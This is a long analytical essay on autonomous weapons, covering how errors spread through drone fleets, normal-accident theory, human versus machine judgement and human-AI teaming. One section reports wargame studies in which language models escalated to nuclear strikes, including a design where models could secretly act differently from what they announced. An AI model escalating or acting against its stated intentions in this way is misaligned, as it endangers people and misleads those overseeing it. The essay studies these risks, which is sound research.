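The prediction that unmanaged automation ends in autonomous weapons implies that nobody quite decides to build them, and some of this history fits. Software that can find a truck again after losing track of it has most of the capabilities required to search for trucks. Maven grew from a tool for sorting video into one that recommends attacks. Small Wars Journal warns that armies review a weapon when they buy it, but a software update a week later may greatly expand what it can do. Commanders under pressure may also come to see removing the human as a practical necessity, and make it normal practice before anyone has approved it as policy.

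But several of the clearest steps were deliberate. The Harpy's designers set out to build a munition that would find radars by itself. Someone in Russia built a drone with a camera, a computer and no way to receive a pilot's commands. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, the people who ran the test near Bakhmut knew the purpose of the mode they switched on. Even Maven's growth did not surprise everyone. Thousands of Google employees protested against their company's work on it in 2018 because they feared it would contribute to lethal strikes.

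In 2026, the United States openly chose to speed up its military use of AI. In January, the Pentagon published a strategy that called for adopting AI at "wartime speed". In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, a permanent programme with its own budget, by the end of September. According to DefenseScoop (2026), Feinberg promised in his memo the stable funding needed for "deliberate, sustained development". The government also barred the AI company Anthropic from military work after the company refused to support autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Anthropic's Claude model had been part of Maven since late 2024. Americans for Responsible Innovation concludes that the Pentagon has made a "deliberate institutional judgment" that the benefits of rapid adoption outweigh the risks.

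That judgment was about how quickly to adopt AI, and it doesn't show that anyone chose to make human approval a formality. American officials still say that people decide on every strike. France also wants more autonomy in its weapons, but it rules out fully autonomous ones and permits partial autonomy under a commander's control.

Drones and targeting software therefore support different parts of the prediction. People designed, tested and launched the drones that select their own targets, so managing such programmes more closely would not prevent these weapons if the managers want them. Drift better describes what may have happened to the officers who approve targets. Their formal authority stayed the same while the lists grew, and a review can shrink from half an hour to 20 seconds without anyone explicitly deciding to shorten it. The Israeli military's statement requires an independent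 examination of every target but sets no minimum time for one.

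## How errors in autonomous weapons spread before anyone can stop them

A weapon that chooses its own targets may repeat a mistake until someone notices and manages to stop it, whereas an officer who approves targets one at a time, however hastily, can stop after a bad strike. Scharre, an American defence analyst, therefore judges such weapons by their damage potential, the harm they could do between the first error and a person regaining control.

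### How the damage adds up

Scharre compares four weapons that home in on enemy radars and could all use the same seeker and software. Pilots fire one of them, the American HARM missile, at a known or likely radar. It flies for about four and a half minutes, so a faulty seeker has little time or space to lock onto a wrong target. Another, the Harpy drone, can search for over two and a half hours, which makes that error more likely, although the drone can still destroy only one target.

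The other two weapons are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return to base. One sends each target for approval to a controller, who can refuse further attacks once something goes wrong. The second needs no approval, and could stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours and keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. All four weapons could have the same software fault, but it could do by far the most damage in this drone.

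A short formula shows how errors add up across a fleet.

wrongful attacks = units × attacks per minute × share that are wrong × minutes until stopped

Suppose fifty drones each attack once every five minutes, and 5% of their attacks hit something they should not. If their army takes ten minutes to stop them, they make 100 attacks, about five of them wrongful. A single drone would make two attacks in that time, and on average one wrongful attack in every ten such incidents.

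| Minutes until stopped | 1 drone | 50 drones | 500 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5 | 50 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 30 | 300 |

An army that makes its fleet ten times larger must stop it ten times faster to keep the damage from a fault the same. Sending the stop command may take a second, but somebody first has to find out that a strike went wrong and realise that the software is at fault, and the signal then has to reach the drones, perhaps through jamming. A fault does show up sooner in a larger fleet. If each drone makes a wrongful attack every 100 minutes on average, a fleet of fifty makes one every two minutes.

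Ammunition also limits the damage. At this rate, a drone would need twelve missiles to keep attacking for an hour. If each carried four, the fifty drones would run out after 20 minutes and make about ten wrongful attacks in total, even if the army took longer to stop them.

### Why copies fail together

Machines that run the same software usually share its faults, whereas soldiers in the same situation often reach different conclusions. Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of people across a battlefield would all make exactly the same mistake.

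Shared faults can make a fleet of drones more dangerous than a group of soldiers, even if the fleet's average error rate is no higher. Suppose each of fifty soldiers has a 1% chance of attacking a wrong target on any given day, independently of the others. Together they average one such attack every two days, and five or more of them err on the same day only about once in 7,000 days. Now suppose fifty drones share a fault that is triggered on 1% of days and makes each drone attack one wrong target. The average is still one wrongful attack every two days, but the attacks come fifty at a time, on one day in every 100 on average. Even if machines turned out to break the laws of war less often than soldiers, they could still commit many more violations in a single day.

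According to Scharre, the onboard computers of eight American F-22 fighters all shut down as the planes crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. The date line was well known, but no test had revealed how the software would react to it.

Scharre thinks fully autonomous Patriot batteries could have shot down many more friendly aircraft in 2003. The army had sixty batteries in the field, and the error that destroyed a British Tornado could have recurred. Within days, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the battery and destroyed its radar. After the Tornado's loss, people put the batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing, but a Patriot still shot down a friendly F/A-18.

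People's errors can be correlated too, particularly when they rely on the same machines, so soldiers differ less from autonomous weapons than the calculation suggests. Patriot crews had all learned to trust the same system, and officers who check targets against the same outdated map will overlook the same school. But a soldier who sees something unexpected can still refuse to fire, even if the rest of the unit fires.

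### What sets off the errors

Software that learns from examples may fail in unfamiliar conditions and still report high confidence. Scharre describes an experiment on neural networks that generally recognised objects about as well as people do. When shown patterns that looked to humans like static or wavy lines, the networks identified the patterns as animals or other objects with over 99.6% confidence. A designer might program a drone to hold fire whenever its software reports low confidence, but this precaution would not prevent errors like these.

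Errors can also occur because conditions change after launch. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, includes this cause. If a ceasefire began while a drone was searching for targets, its software could recognise an enemy truck correctly, but attacking it would still be wrong.

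Enemies have good reason to cause errors deliberately. They may feed a weapon false data, take over its software or exploit its predictable habits, and a trick that works on one drone will probably work on every copy. A soldier who heard a radio order to attack friendly forces would suspect a ruse, but a drone might carry it out. An army could cut the radio link to keep hackers out, but Scharre points out that malicious software could still get in during maintenance, and without the link nobody could call the drone back.

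Ordinary coding faults are unavoidable in large programs. Scharre cites estimates of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code across the software industry, and 0.1 to 0.5 after very rigorous testing. Even at the lower rates, the more than 20 million lines of code in the F-35 fighter would contain at least 2,000 errors. Most would presumably be harmless, but testers cannot be sure of finding the rest because they cannot try every combination of circumstances.

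Opposing systems can also interact in ways that neither side expected. Armies keep their software secret, so neither side can test its weapons against the other's before a war. Stock traders also cannot test their programs against their rivals', and in 2010 interactions between trading programs helped turn a fall in share prices into a crash within minutes.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

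In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure causes another before anyone can work out what is happening.

Perrow's main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. As Scharre recounts, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag for other equipment hid the warning light. Pressure then rose until a relief valve opened. The valve stuck open, and its indicator light failed.

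All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. By then, a third of the water around the core had escaped. Nobody died, but the cleanup cost $1 billion. The danger came from the combination of faults that were each simple enough to prevent.

Scharre interprets the 2003 loss of the F/A-18 similarly. In his account, the Patriot battery detected a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the system to "ready" to prepare for an attack, unaware or forgetting that it was in automatic mode and would fire at once. The interceptor then hit the fighter, possibly just because it was nearby, though investigators never established why.

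Other researchers, including Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, study "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous systems with very few accidents. Their staff are highly trained, expect failure and learn from near misses. The US Navy's submarine service is a good example. It lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After the last of these losses, it introduced a safety programme called SUBSAFE, which covers design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003, it had lost only one more submarine, which the programme had not certified, compared with about 13 expected at the old rate.

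Submarine technology also improved over those decades, so SUBSAFE may not fully explain the result. But the result is still hard to reconcile with a strong version of Perrow's theory. The theory is also difficult to refute because it does not specify how often accidents should happen, so one accident in a thousand years would fit it as well as one a month.

Scharre accepts the Navy's success but doubts that every army could repeat it with every autonomous weapon. Russian submarines have had far more accidents, and even organisations devoted to safety can misjudge their risks. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The agency lost *Columbia* fewer than 100 missions later.

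Weapons also face opposing armies that look for ways to make them fail and try new methods when old ones stop working, whereas everyone at a power station wants it to work safely. Lessons from past near misses may therefore become outdated quickly. Perrow's theory is more useful as advice to designers, who can leave enough time between one attack and the next for people to react to a failure that nobody predicted.

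### When both sides' machines react to each other

One mistaken attack can lead to many more if each side's machines automatically return fire. Suppose they answer each attack with an average of 1.5 attacks, and each reply takes 30 seconds. A single mistaken attack then leads to about 58 attacks in the tenth round, five minutes later. If they answer with an average of 0.8 attacks, the exchange dies out after about five attacks in total.

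Whether a conflict escalates depends on how strongly the weapons respond to attack, and their speed determines how far it escalates before people can stop it. Armies could program their weapons to respond with less force than was used against them, but each army might fear that restraint would invite attack.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls a spiral of automated retaliation a "flash war". *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme case in which states let AI command millions of drones and program fixed "red lines" into them. One border violation triggers a response that crosses a more serious line, and the war escalates until almost everyone is dead. This scenario requires states to automate every step up to all-out war and leave nobody able to interrupt, and it is not evidence that such a war is likely.

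A smaller mistake could still start a war between people. Scharre worries about armed autonomous drones patrolling a border during a crisis. A drone might correctly identify an enemy vehicle and attack it when its government wanted to avoid any shooting. The software would have worked as designed, but in effect it would have started hostilities without a human deciding to.

In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) add that faster conventional wars could make nuclear ones more likely. A government that expects to lose within hours may threaten or use nuclear weapons sooner. They also think autonomous systems might sometimes give a government more time, so faster fighting does not necessarily leave its leaders with less.

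A false alarm in 1983 shows how valuable it can be for a person to have time to assess a machine's warning. A Soviet system reported five incoming American missiles, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because he thought a real first strike would involve far more. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the satellite warning. A machine programmed to pass on every warning would have reported an attack to Petrov's superiors, though nobody knows how they would have responded.

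### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also tested how language models behave when they lead countries in a crisis. In each simulation, eight copies of the same model each led a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios.

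All five models escalated at first, even in a scenario that began without a conflict, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the whole game. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. In the peaceful scenario, nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and 7% of actions by a version of GPT-4 without safety training. Rivera and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept, and developers have long since replaced these models.

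In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, totaling 329 turns, in which two models led rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

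At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight concessions.

The rules of the game help explain these results. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so they may have refused to make concessions partly because conceding generally led to losing.

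GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, a difference the rules do not explain. Payne suggests that safety training made the model reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use. The study collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2, to multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

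The two results are closer than they look, because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers and Payne counted whole games. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include nuclear use at least once. The rest of the difference may come from Payne's rules, the models' reactions to each other or the different models involved.

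A model's answers can also depend on details that should not matter. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power facing an opponent that could not retaliate. With the two sides evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93% of 30 runs in English but only 17% of 30 in Japanese. Touchent had deliberately made launching the winning move and left civilians out of the prompt, so the 93% is weak evidence of how the model would advise a real government.

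None of these experiments tested people on the same scenarios, and they can't show how likely a real crisis is to escalate. But they show that a model can seem restrained in one test and aggressive in another. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so bad advice is a more immediate danger than a model launching missiles. An officer who asks a model once cannot tell whether it would give the same answer again.

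### How to contain an error

Armies can limit the damage without making their software perfect. A timer that switches a drone off after ten minutes limits how long it can keep making errors, even if nobody has noticed a problem. Restricting the drone to an area without civilians, or to targets as distinctive as radars, reduces the share of attacks that are wrong. These limits also make the weapons less useful to armies, since the Harpy is useful because it can wait for hours over a large area.

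Designers must also choose what a weapon does if it loses contact with its operators. Scharre distinguishes three options. A "fail-safe" drone attacks only targets people have already approved, a "fail-dangerous" one may also defend itself with limited force, and a "fail-deadly" one may attack new targets it finds. The fail-safe option is the safest, but it lets an enemy prevent attacks on new targets by jamming the link.

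When communications work, Scharre would have a person approve each attack. One American system for shooting down rockets and mortar shells automatically marks off the airspace around friendly aircraft, but a person must still approve each shot. UNIDIR doubts that teaming people with automation in this way is enough to prevent accidents, because automation can leave operators overloaded and unaware of what the system is doing. Both views can be right, since an operator who mistakenly approves one shot, as the Patriot crew did, may still stop the system from repeating the error.

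Testing can reduce errors, but proving that they are rare takes many trials. To be 95% confident that a weapon mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy less than once in 10,000 encounters, testers would need about 30,000 encounters without a single mistake. At a rate of one in 10,000, a campaign with a million encounters would still produce about 100 mistakes. The trials would also have to resemble the war, but an enemy will try to create conditions that they did not cover.

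Some people argue that uncrewed weapons could make escalation less likely, because a government that loses a drone has no dead crew to avenge. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off retaliatory strikes shortly before they were due to begin, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

The argument doesn't cover the people a country's machines kill, only the machines it loses. Governments may also send drones into places where they would not risk a pilot, which creates more opportunities for a clash. The restraint in 2019 depended on a president having hours to reconsider. An automatic system programmed to return fire would have responded before anyone could ask how many people would die.

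## Whether people are rational enough to correct machines

A president with hours to reconsider a strike can still make a bad decision. To correct a machine, people must notice its errors and judge them reasonably well. Since the 1950s, psychologists have found many flaws in human judgement, usually by comparing it with rational decision-making, which means choosing the option with the best expected result, given consistent beliefs and aims. Some writers conclude from this research that humans are the weak part of any weapon system, while others conclude that people need procedures that expose their errors.

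### What weakened confidence in human judgement

In the 1950s, the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon argued that nobody can meet the rational standard outside very simple problems. A chess player looking for the best possible move would have to examine more games than any brain or computer could. Real players consider a few moves and pick one that seems good enough. Simon called this "satisficing", and he called decision-making within limits of knowledge, time and computing power "bounded rationality". He did not consider satisficing foolish, and for an officer with 11 seconds to assess a missile, it is the only sensible approach.

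In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, for example about which prisoners would break parole. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in almost all of them. A review by William Grove and colleagues in 2000 covered 136 such studies. Formulas were clearly better in 63 and experts in 8, with little difference in the rest.

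Meehl allowed for one kind of exception. A formula may correctly predict that a man will go to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg can make a better prediction. Human supervisors are valuable mainly because they can spot such exceptions. But experts also tend to see exceptions where there are none, and overrule a formula that was right.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people make predictable errors even in simple problems. In a 1973 experiment, they gave participants short personality descriptions and asked how likely each person was to be an engineer. They told one group that the descriptions came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other group that the pool had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. The first group's answers averaged 50% and the second's 55%. Someone who answers 50% for the first pool should answer about 84% for the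 same description in the second, because the initial odds that the person is an engineer are more than five times as high.

The participants almost ignored the base rate, the share of engineers in the pool. Soldiers who do the same will trust an alarm too much when real attacks are rare. Kahneman and Tversky explained these errors, or biases, as side effects of mental shortcuts that usually work.

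Gerd Gigerenzer, another psychologist, replied that many of these experiments use unfamiliar formats that make people seem worse at reasoning than they are. In 1995, he and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people similar problems in either percentages or counts, such as "8 out of 10". People answered 16% of the problems correctly with percentages and 46% with counts.

Gigerenzer also argued that shortcuts can be better than elaborate calculation. One rule, "take the best", compares two options on the most informative clue and moves to the next clue only if there is a tie. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested it in 1999 on 20 real-world problems, such as judging which of two schools has more dropouts. On new cases, it was right 71% of the time, compared with 68% for a standard statistical method that weighed every clue. The statistical method had matched the original data better, but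 partly by fitting chance patterns in them.

Simple rules work well as long as conditions resemble those in which people learned them. In war, an enemy who discovers that soldiers identify tanks by their outline will change the outline. The change also defeats software trained on the old outline, so it does not favour machines over people.

### Heller's idealised soldier

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, uses the research on biases to defend autonomous weapons. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that critics compare these weapons with an idealised soldier who sees the world accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and reliably acts on sound conclusions, and that no such soldier exists.

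Heller discusses a scenario from Human Rights Watch in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Human Rights Watch expects a human to recognise the game, whereas a machine might detect two armed people and a third one running. Heller accepts that, if the guns looked real, a human could understand the scene better than a machine. But he asks readers to imagine a recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, has recently seen a close friend die, and meets two fifteen-year-olds who look armed during a noisy battle.

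The experiments he cites are worrying. In one, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people nobody had positively identified as combatants. In another, anxiety nearly doubled police officers' error rate in deciding whether to shoot, to almost 20%. Patriot operators identified the same simulated aircraft differently depending on the order in which they received information about it. In a realistic simulation of a ship's air defence, experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

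Training seems to help little. A US Army review considered techniques such as imagining the opposite of one's decision, but concluded that soldiers in combat may not have time to use them. Heller therefore also rejects meaningful human control. He expects an operator supervising a weapon during a battle to have most of the same limits as a soldier, as well as automation bias.

He prefers what the engineer M.L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". Before the fighting, when there is time for deliberate thought, people decide which targets a weapon may lawfully attack and whether it can do so at least as well as soldiers would.

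### Why human error does not settle the question

Heller's evidence shows that soldiers make many mistakes, but comparing them with machines also requires an error rate for the machines. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) object that he compares real humans with an imagined machine. They trace two of his accuracy figures, both about 95%, to company publicity. One came from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels.

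Even if a detector really is 95% accurate, most of the people it flags on a battlefield could be unarmed. Suppose it is right about 95% of armed people and 95% of unarmed people, and that 10 of the 1,000 people in a neighbourhood are armed. It will flag nine or ten of the armed people and about 50 of the unarmed ones, so more than 80% of those it flags will be unarmed. Anyone who reads "95% accurate" as "95% of its targets are armed" makes the same error as Kahneman and Tversky's participants.

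Bo (2025) points out in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that statistics on human targeting errors are also lacking, so there is no benchmark for judging machines. She thinks the opposition between humans and machines is artificial, because armies mostly combine them. The error rate that matters would then be that of an officer using targeting software.

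Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that his claim is a prediction that evidence could refute. He does not say that machines are already better, and he puts the burden of proof on any state that wants to use autonomous weapons. He thinks that proof may be decades away for close fighting in cities, or may never come. He also thinks it is wrong to reject a weapon that would kill fewer civilians merely because it is not human.

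This is a reasonable standard, but it still relies on the human judgement that Heller distrusts. Officials have to decide whether the proof is good enough, often under pressure from rivals and manufacturers. They can also make bad decisions in calm settings. The people who gave Patriot its overly broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles were not under fire, yet those criteria contributed to the destruction of a British Tornado. Heller himself says that certification reduces such problems but does not eliminate them.

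Heller also writes that humans belong in the loop unless people can trust the weapon. But a weapon can be trustworthy in one place and dangerous in another, or become dangerous after an enemy changes tactics, so somebody has to notice when it no longer deserves trust. Most of the experiments he cites tested quick decisions under stress, so they provide little evidence about whether investigators with a month and a full set of recordings could find a machine's errors.

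In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger, makes the case for human judgement through one of his own mistakes. He writes that twenty hours into a battle in Afghanistan in August 2009, his platoon was looking for enemy fighters on a mountain. Intercepted radio messages, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was close. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers.

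Ramos thinks software that compared these reports and pointed out contradictions might have helped. He still wants a person to make the decision in close ground combat. He argues that soldiers can use behaviour and context to work out whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, whereas a computer only matches patterns.

Ramos's story fits Heller's argument at least as well as his own, since an experienced leader with good information made the wrong choice. And we can't tell how often a computer would be wrong about the child just from knowing that it matches patterns. The two men disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, and Heller expects machines to surpass soldiers there first.

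### What happens when people judge alongside machines

People sometimes overcorrect after a machine makes a mistake. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to make predictions, such as how well business students had done, and let them stake a bonus on either their own forecasts or those of a statistical model. Those who had seen the model at work, including its errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than a person. The researchers called this "algorithm aversion". In later experiments, people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

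People can trust a machine too much before its first visible failure and too little afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions, and that other research found people discount correct AI advice.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely results vary, but worse than the better of the people or the AI alone by 0.23.

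The outcome depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. A study that used the same design for different tasks illustrates this.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
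| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement.

Human review can make an accurate machine's results worse. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of a machine's wrong answers to yes-or-no questions, but also overrules 10% of its right ones. If the machine gets 70 out of 100 questions right, the reviewer corrects 15 answers and spoils 7, which raises the score to 78. If the machine gets 90 right, the same reviewer corrects 5 and spoils 9, which lowers the score to 86. This reviewer improves the result only if the machine is wrong more than about 17% of the time.

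However, a score that counts all errors equally can be misleading for weapons. Suppose the 100 questions are proposed attacks, 10 of them wrongful, and the reviewer can only refuse. The reviewer stops 5 wrongful attacks and 9 justified ones. The score falls from 90 to 86, but wrongful attacks fall from 10 to 5. An army that cares more about not killing civilians than about missing a target should keep this reviewer, even though the combination would count as a failure in the experiments.

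*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) again found a loss, this time in experiments with generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the average loss had disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues counted only studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that designers were learning. For the 2026 paper, AI agents searched the literature and extracted results from 420 papers. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

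Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. That makes sense, because a reviewer who repeats the machine's work has more chances to spoil good answers than one who adds something new. But the experiments with divided work may also have differed in other ways that explain the better results. The 2024 analysis had included only three experiments of this kind, too few to show a clear benefit.

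People are therefore most likely to improve on a machine's decisions if they are better at the task or have information it lacks, such as that a building has become a school. Their advantage in skill is shrinking as AI improves. Situations unfamiliar to the AI may not give people an advantage either. *Confirmation bias* cites a study of three difficult tasks in which people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone, even on examples unlike its training data.

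### Lawless's case for debate

William Lawless, a mathematician and psychologist at Paine College in Georgia, thinks researchers have been wrong to focus on individuals. In *Interdependent Autonomous Human–Machine Systems* (2022), he argues that models of rational choice work in stable, familiar conditions but fail under uncertainty or conflict, when people do better by arguing about the trade-offs. In a courtroom, for example, two equally competent lawyers present opposite cases to a neutral judge or jury, and the verdict can be sound even if neither lawyer is impartial.

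*A Quantum-like Model of Interdependence for Embodied Human–Machine Teams* (Lawless, Moskowitz and Doctor, 2023) cites Richard Mann, a mathematician at the University of Leeds, for the claim that rational beliefs fail under uncertainty and conflict. Mann's work offers limited support for this claim. His 2018 paper, *Collective decision making by rational individuals*, models people who learn from each other's choices. He concluded that fully rational individuals could produce the apparently random behaviour that researchers see in real groups, because individuals know different things. This suggests that groups can look irrational to an outsider who lacks their information, but it does not show that rational choice breaks down or that debate repairs it.

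Lawless's main evidence for debate comes from two American nuclear weapons sites, which store highly radioactive waste in underground tanks. In the 1990s, the Department of Energy set up citizen boards to advise it on the cleanup. The Hanford board, in Washington State, sought consensus, so a few members could block a recommendation. The Savannah River board, in South Carolina, decided by majority vote. Lawless (2020), in *Quantum-Like Interdependence Theory Advances Autonomous Human–Machine Teams (A-HMTs)*, reports that Savannah River closed two tanks in 1997 and several more later, while Hanford had only recently begun to close its first. He adds that majority voting made relations on the board friendlier.

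He also describes how the Savannah River board helped end a deadlock. The Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had argued for almost seven years about restarting tank closures. In 2011, the board put strong public pressure on both to act.

The voting rule may have contributed to the difference between the sites, but two sites are too few to tell how much. Hanford has 177 tanks, many of which have leaked, and Savannah River has 51. The federal law that has made tanks easier to close since 2005 covers South Carolina and Idaho but not Washington, where Hanford is. Both boards only give advice. Lawless was a founding member of the Savannah River board, so he knows it well but is not a neutral judge of it. Closing tanks faster is not necessarily better, since a board that delayed an unsafe closure would have done its job.

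Lawless cites other support, including a Japanese experiment in which majority rules brought out a wider range of considerations than consensus rules did in discussions about where to store nuclear waste. But majority voting doesn't guarantee open debate, because a majority can ignore objections that a group seeking consensus would have to answer. A vote aboard the *Vincennes* would probably have gone against the one officer who suspected an airliner, whereas giving that officer the right to block the shot could have saved 290 people.

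### The "quantum-like" mathematics

Lawless compares teams, only as an analogy, with entangled particles, which physicists cannot fully describe one at a time. He describes three effects. "Bistability" means that a situation supports two opposed interpretations. The "measurement problem" means that recording one interpretation, or forcing everyone to agree on it, hides the other. "Non-factorability" means that nobody can separate a team's result into individual contributions, or settle a dispute without an outside judge.

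These three effects are useful reminders, but they are too flexible to predict much, since it is hard to think of an accident that would not fit at least one of them. Lawless lists one accident, the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, under both bistability and the measurement problem. He calls the division into three effects arbitrary, and he applies it to accidents whose outcomes he already knows.

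His equations do not make the theory more precise. One uses entropy, *S*, a measure of uncertainty in bits, to represent the interdependence of two team members, A and B.

S(A,B) ≤ S(A) + S(B)

The inequality is that the uncertainty about both together is at most the sum of the uncertainties about each. But this is true of any two things, whether or not they depend on each other. It holds for two separate coin tosses, which have one bit of entropy each and two bits together. It also holds if someone glues the coins side by side so that they always match, in which case each still has one bit but the pair has only one.

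A pair of entangled particles can have zero entropy as a whole while each particle has one bit, so S(A,B) is smaller than S(A). This is impossible for coins. Lawless would have to measure something similar in a team to show that teams resemble entangled particles in this way, and he does not do so in any of his six case studies. Some of his statistical evidence is also weak. He reports an almost perfect fit between how overstaffed oil companies were and how far their share prices fell in a 2020 shock, but the sample contained only five companies.

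A simpler argument for debate, which does not require this mathematics, is that people find flaws in their opponents' arguments more easily than in their own.

### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many more Afghans at the city's airport. The military had intelligence that the next attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla. Operators followed a white Corolla for about eight hours, driven by Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American nutrition charity.

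An Air Force general, Sami Said, investigated and blamed confirmation bias, people's tendency to seek and favour evidence for what they already believe. As Heller recounts, the military expected an attack from a car of that make at that location. The operators therefore disregarded signs that did not fit, such as the charity's presence and people moving around the compound. They also seem to have neglected the base rate of white Corollas, which are among the most common cars in Kabul.

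Heller rightly uses the strike as evidence against human judgement. But it also weakens his case for certification, because eight hours of watching did not lead to the careful thought he expects when people have time. No autonomous weapon was involved, though a machine ordered to find a white Corolla at that address might have attacked the same car.

Said recommended that teams planning such strikes include a "red team" whose job is to challenge the others' conclusions. A red team could have asked how many white Corollas were in the area and what the driver would be doing if he were innocent. The recommendation is sensible, but it isn't evidence that red teams work.

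Experiments suggest that red teams help, depending on who does the challenging. In a 2002 study, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had 201 employees and managers make decisions in groups of three. Groups whose members disagreed from the start searched for information in a less one-sided way. Appointing someone to argue against the group's preference was less effective. An officer assigned to play the critic may not argue seriously, so a red team should include people who doubt the plan or have their own sources of information.

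Debate can also help people judge machines that know more than they do. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. The debaters could quote the story, and a program checked their quotations, so the judges had some reliable facts. But in war, an enemy may have faked the evidence that both debaters quote.

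### How imperfect people can catch errors

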